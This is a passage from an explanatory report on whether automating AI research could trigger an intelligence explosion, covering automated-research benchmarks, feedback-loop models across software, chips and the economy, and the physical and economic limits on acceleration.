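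Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed AI models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

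AI agents at Anthropic have completed a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

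OpenAI combines several research tests, such as finding faults and speeding up code, into an index of progress towards self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The models are getting better at such tasks, but nobody has established how much research effort a point on the index represents. Results on the individual tests also do not always rise together. On OpenAI's version of the NanoGPT test, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5 percent, while Sol scored 9.7 percent.

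METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress doubled, mostly because of AI help with code. This estimate is a more direct measure of the final result than the poll's fourfold gain, but it cannot simply replace that figure in the calculation, because it measures progress in capability, while the poll concerns the work of individual staff.

At Anthropic, faster coding has already shifted delays to other stages of work. The company describes human code review as a new bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law to explain it. Its staff also produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Automated reviewers may ease part of the review bottleneck. In a test on past changes, a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on the company's website.

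### The case for an approaching explosion

Chan and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold. They think newer systems are probably approaching it. AI research takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so companies may automate it before most other work. If the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete research projects that take people several months.

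The resulting workforce could be equivalent to about 20 million researchers. This figure comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 that models use on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction and assume that expert AI systems would cost no more to run than today's. The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity to generate text would go to research, including the part that now serves customers.

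Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be an increase of several hundredfold or more. How much this would help depends on how easily labour can replace experiments (the elasticity of substitution, σ). If staff account for one third of research costs and the supply of chips is fixed, a 1,000-fold increase in labour would raise research effort tenfold if σ is 1, but only 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5.

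Chan and colleagues expect a tenfold acceleration within about 17 months of full automation, based on averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). In their projection, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

This speed depends on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect duplicated work to keep the increase below twofold. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, progress would still accelerate but would take about 37 months to become ten times as fast. The value of r is also uncertain, since two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90 percent ranges extend below 1.

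Their conclusion can be correct even if the loop is weak today, because full automation would change the cost shares. With a return to research of 1, the cost-share formula would give a strength between 0.98 and 1.95 if AI labour made up all research effort. If experiments still took half the budget, the range would be 0.49 to 0.98, with the upper end just below the threshold.

Experiments could well keep such a share. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts very rapid automation, yet it projects that the leading company will use only 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. AI labour would then take 13 to 22 percent of the computing power spent on those two uses, and the formula would give a strength between 0.12 and 0.43. These figures are predictions, and a higher return to research would raise the strength.

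The same missing figures matter to both sides. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish this breakdown themselves. OpenAI must already have some of these figures, since it calculated that the share for coding had grown 100-fold.

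## Loops that run through chips and the wider economy

A shortage of chips holds back research less if AI also helps make chips. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and m = 0.5, the growth rate fell with every doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose m was 0.5 because research effort depended equally on AI labour and on a fixed number of chips. If AI also helps produce chips, the growth rate holds steady when the supply grows by 26 percent for every doubling of efficiency, and it rises if the supply grows faster.

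The 26 percent figure assumes that σ, which measures how well AI labour can replace chips, is 1. If σ is lower, chip supply has to keep up more closely, and the required growth rises towards 59 percent per doubling.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops by what AI improves. AI can write better software for existing chips, design better chips for existing factories to make, or build more factories and more chips. The last column of the table gives the room for improvement in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

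| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips or make the equipment for producing them | Many months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
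| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. Each probability is for one loop running alone after AI has taken over all the work in it, and does not account for regulation or conflict. The probability for software is based on an estimate that efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of research labour, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

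The chip loops have better odds for two reasons. First, hardware research has had a return of about 5. This return will shrink if AI adds only labour or if chips approach their physical limits, but it has a long way to fall before it reaches 1. Second, chip production needs few new ideas. If robots can build robots, mines, power plants and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials rises faster than technology improves. Trammell and Korinek also describe fully automated production as a state in which machines can replicate themselves.

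AI will probably take over the three kinds of work in the order the table lists them. AI companies can record their own researchers at work and test software on a computer. Chip researchers often learn their skills as apprentices outside the AI companies, and they have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Factories also need advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow.

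As in Burtsev's model, the delays limit how fast each loop can amplify a gain. If one trip around the loop multiplies a small gain by 1.3, a loop with three-month trips nearly triples the gain in a year, while a loop that must wait three years for a new factory on every trip takes twelve years to do the same.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the software and chip technology loops together, and at 90 percent for all three loops. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be 82 percent, so the 75 percent estimate implies that they tend to succeed or fail together. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down, and the loops through chips start a slower acceleration later.

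### Two fading loops that accelerate together

Two loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other. The numbers in the following example are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.6, for instance, means that a 1 percent gain in software raises the amount by which software improves each year by 0.6 percent.

| | Effect on yearly software improvement | Effect on yearly chip improvement |
|---|---|---|
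| 1 percent better software | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| 1 percent better chips | +0.5% | +0.5% |

If chips stop improving, software's growth rate falls by 24 percent each time software doubles, because its yearly improvement grows more slowly than software itself. If software stops improving instead, the growth rate of chips falls by 29 percent per doubling.

If chips improve by about 0.9 percent each time software improves by 1 percent, each such step raises the yearly software improvement by 1.05 percent. Better software contributes 0.6 percent of that rise and better chips contribute 0.45 percent, measured in percentage points. The same step raises the yearly chip improvement by 0.95 percent. Both yearly improvements therefore grow faster than the technologies themselves, so both growth rates rise.

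The outcome depends on the table's *dominant eigenvalue*, which comes from the mix of gains that produces further gains in the same proportions. Here that mix is 1 percent in software to about 0.9 percent in chips. With this mix, each technology's yearly improvement rises by 1.05 times the gain in that technology, and this common factor is the eigenvalue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for any number of connected technologies. As Cunningham and colleagues state it, growth accelerates without outside help if the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. The combined reproduction number of 1.1 in Burtsev's example of two laboratories is also an eigenvalue.

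Two technologies accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Software falls short by 0.4 and chips by 0.5, which multiply to 0.2. The cross-effects are 0.5 each and multiply to 0.25, so the pair accelerates. If both cross-effects were 0.44, their product would be 0.19 and the pair would slow down. Each technology also has to help the other. If better software helped chip research but better chips did nothing for software, the product would be zero, and both would slow down as before.

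An eigenvalue just above 1 makes growth accelerate very gradually. In the example, each doubling of software takes 97 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the growth rate takes almost 15 years to double, and the equations reach infinity only after 29 years.

### How earnings pay for computing power

Better AI can also help AI companies get more chips without designing or building any, because the companies can buy chips with the money customers pay for better models. Customers' use of the models also produces training data. Cunningham and colleagues apply this economic loop both to a single company, where output means revenue, and to a country, where it means gross domestic product (GDP). They consider it self-evident that the loop already exists for single companies.

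The paper shows that the strengths of the economic loops add to that of the software loop. One economic loop pays for training compute and data, and another pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. The paper leaves measuring these strengths to future work, but its sources allow a rough guess for AI companies. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year. Over the same period, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. Each 1 percent gain in effective compute has therefore accompanied a revenue gain of about 0.4 percent.

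If spending on training compute keeps pace with revenue, the first economic loop has a strength of about 0.4. The second adds nearly 0.3 if the return to research is 1 and computing makes up two-thirds of research costs. In the earlier calibration, the software loop had a strength of 0.56, or 0.12 after correcting for staff's share of research costs. Adding the three gives a total between 0.8 and 1.3, so the wider loop could be close to the threshold even though the software loop alone is well below it.

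This guess is probably too high. Revenue has also grown because more customers have started to use AI, and some of them would have done so even without better models. Outside investment funds most of the companies' spending, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so investors can make the loop stronger than revenue alone would, or interrupt it.

For the economy as a whole, the loop is still extremely weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. Effective compute would grow more than 1,700-fold in that time at its recent pace, so each 1 percent increase in compute would raise output by only about 0.001 percent.

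A company can grow by attracting money that people used to spend on other things, but an economy cannot grow this way. If AI spending made up 1 percent of world output and tripled every year while output grew by 3 percent, it would exceed total output in less than five years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list "run out of GDP" among the best arguments against acceleration, citing forthcoming work by Basil Halperin. Growth in AI spending would have to slow to the economy's growth rate well before spending reached total output, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

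Potlogea and Ho (2025) are more optimistic in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They report that growth surges more easily than expected in GATE, a model that links AI development to the economy, and that the model's results support much larger investments in AI. This shows that large investments could pay off if AI automates work as the model assumes, but not that savers will provide the money before they see returns.

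### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues' model includes the economic loop and a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Researchers in every sector face diminishing returns. Growth becomes explosive, by which they mean faster than exponential, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh those diminishing returns.

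In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues list the quantities needed to apply the condition: labour's share of income, how steeply returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI performs. If AI performs the same share everywhere, 13 percent is enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent doubles the economy's steady growth rate.

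A simplified calculation shows how so little automation could suffice. For a single loop, the condition was r × s > 1, where s is AI's share of research effort. When better software and better chips both add to the supply of AI labour, their products add up:

r(software) × s(software) + r(chips) × s(chips) > 1

If the return is 1 for software, as in the earlier calibration, and 5 for chips, then 13 percent automation in both gives a sum of 0.13 + 0.65 = 0.78, most of it from chips. The economic loop has to supply the remaining 0.22 needed to reach 1. If output rises by 1 percent and spending on chips rises with it, AI labour increases by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 4.5 percent, once the gains in software and chip technology are included.

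That increase feeds back into output in three ways. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income and the return to research in the rest of the economy is 0.32, the estimate by Bloom and his co-authors. The extra machines and buildings raise output by 0.4 percent, the AI workers in production by 0.35 percent and those in general research by 0.19 percent. These total 0.94 percent, just short of the original 1 percent. With slightly more than 13 percent automation, every gain in output leads to an equal or larger one.

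The result therefore depends heavily on chips. If the return to chip research were 2.5 instead of 5, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 20 percent. Davidson and colleagues also find that automating a task in hardware research does much more to bring about explosive growth than automating a task in producing final goods.

In their best-known simulation, based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Under the simplified condition, fully automated software research with a return of 1 is exactly at the threshold, and automating 5 percent of chip research adds 0.25, which puts the total above it.

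Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as illustrative, and in their column they identify its most important assumption, which is that tasks combine with σ equal to 1. Under this assumption, the tasks that only people can do never hold back output, however abundant AI workers become. At σ = 0.5, one doubling of AI labour would reduce AI's share of costs from 13 percent to 7 percent, and the loop would drop far below the threshold.

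The paper replies that AI can keep its share up by learning new tasks. In the example, AI would have to take over work worth about 6 percent of costs while AI labour doubles, and as much again during the next doubling. The paper concludes that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. This conditional claim is sound, but it does not establish how fast AI will learn the remaining tasks.

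The six-year figure is also hard to reconcile with construction times. If a chip factory took three years to build, a gain in chip production could complete the loop only twice in six years. Davidson and colleagues list physical constraints on building computing capacity among the factors that will decide whether and how fast growth takes off. They also warn that output could take many decades to diverge if the loops are only just strong enough.

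### Doubts about growth models

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises two earlier studies, but several of its objections also apply to newer models. It defines explosive growth differently, as world output growing by 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in less than three years.

Its main objection is to how sensitive such models are. If the combined returns are slightly below 1, growth fades, and if they are slightly above 1, output goes to infinity. The two-sector example has the same weakness, because lowering the cross-effects from 0.5 to 0.44 reverses the outcome. No one has measured these effects in AI that precisely. But close to the threshold, an accelerating loop and a fading one look almost the same for years, so a small error in the estimates matters mainly for forecasts of the distant future.

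Another objection is that returns in one industry do not automatically add up to returns for the economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza the more it sells, but people eventually want something else, and a new idea for pizza may be useless for hamburgers. Davidson and colleagues partly account for this by giving each sector its own returns. They still have to assume how much an advance in one sector helps the others, and there is little historical evidence about how strong those links will be when machines do the research.

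The Foundation for American Innovation also argues that people have to buy what the economy produces, and that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. If demand dried up, the economic loop would weaken because AI companies would earn less from each improvement. The objection applies less to the loops that run through software and chips, since a company or government with enough money could keep paying for AI research after consumers had all they wanted.

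The paper predicts that AI will bring a series of S-shaped surges, with a speed-up that could be "quite dramatic" but would not last. It also argues that sustained growth of 30 percent a year is hard to imagine, partly because present institutions could not cope with it. An economy growing at 10 percent a year would fit this forecast and could still pay for far more chips than today's economy can.

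### Limits that delay the loop and limits that end it

Some limits only delay the wider loop, either by making each cycle take longer or by holding back one input until supply catches up. To end the loop, a limit must keep the dominant eigenvalue below 1 permanently.

Building new factories mainly adds a delay to the feedback loop. Chip makers can increase the supply of AI chips faster by converting production lines that make other chips, but only until they run out of lines to convert. If AI chips used a tenth of the suitable lines, conversion could raise their output at most tenfold. Further growth would require new factories or better designs.

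Computing capacity also depends on processors, memory chips, buildings and electric power, which cannot easily substitute for one another. If the supply of processors doubles but the supply of memory grows by only 20 percent, the number of complete machines grows by about 20 percent and the remaining processors go unused. During a shortage of memory or power, AI that designs better processors therefore adds little computing capacity. High prices give companies a reason to build more factories and power plants, but the shortage lasts until they are built.

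The limit on parallel research probably belongs here too, since in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce an explosion eventually.

Local opposition can slow the growth of computing capacity or stop it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite *The Economist*, developers have cancelled American data-centre projects worth $85 billion over the last three years. That is more than OpenAI plans to spend on computing power in all of 2026. Developers lose time if they have to build elsewhere, and capacity could stop growing if opposition spreads to every suitable place. Each wider loop also involves more countries. A software loop could run mostly in the United States, but Forethought expects a loop through chip technology to need companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands,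 any of which could restrict it.

Total output limits AI spending, but whether that limit ends the loop depends on how much AI adds to output. As long as AI adds as little as the surveyed executives expect, the limit rises by only a few percent a year. If AI could do a large part of all work, the limit would rise as AI improved, and it would delay the loop rather than end it.

Only physical limits are certain to end the loop. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many machines are already close to these limits. Electric motors are about 90 percent efficient and the best solar panels exceed 40 percent, so motors can improve by at most about 11 percent and the best panels by less than 2.5-fold. This rules out large gains in efficiency, but an economy can still build more panels. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow 100,000-fold on energy captured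 on Earth, and another billion-fold if people could capture all the sun's energy.

Computing is much further from its limits than motors are. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better with the current approach, and about a million times better if they came close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation needs. The estimate that software could improve a trillionfold is the least certain of these figures. About 100,000-fold of that improvement would make AI learn as efficiently as people do, and the rest is a guess about how far AI could surpass them.

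A distant ceiling does little to slow a loop before the loop reaches it. A ceiling a trillion times above the starting level leaves room for about 40 doublings. In the earlier loop with λ − β = 0.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fortieth doubling would take less than two days and end eleven days before the singularity. Real growth would slow sooner, because returns fall near a ceiling and each trip round the loop takes some minimum time. Current chip technology has room for only a hundredfold gain, so the same loop would reach that ceiling in fewer than seven doublings, when a doubling still took more than five months.
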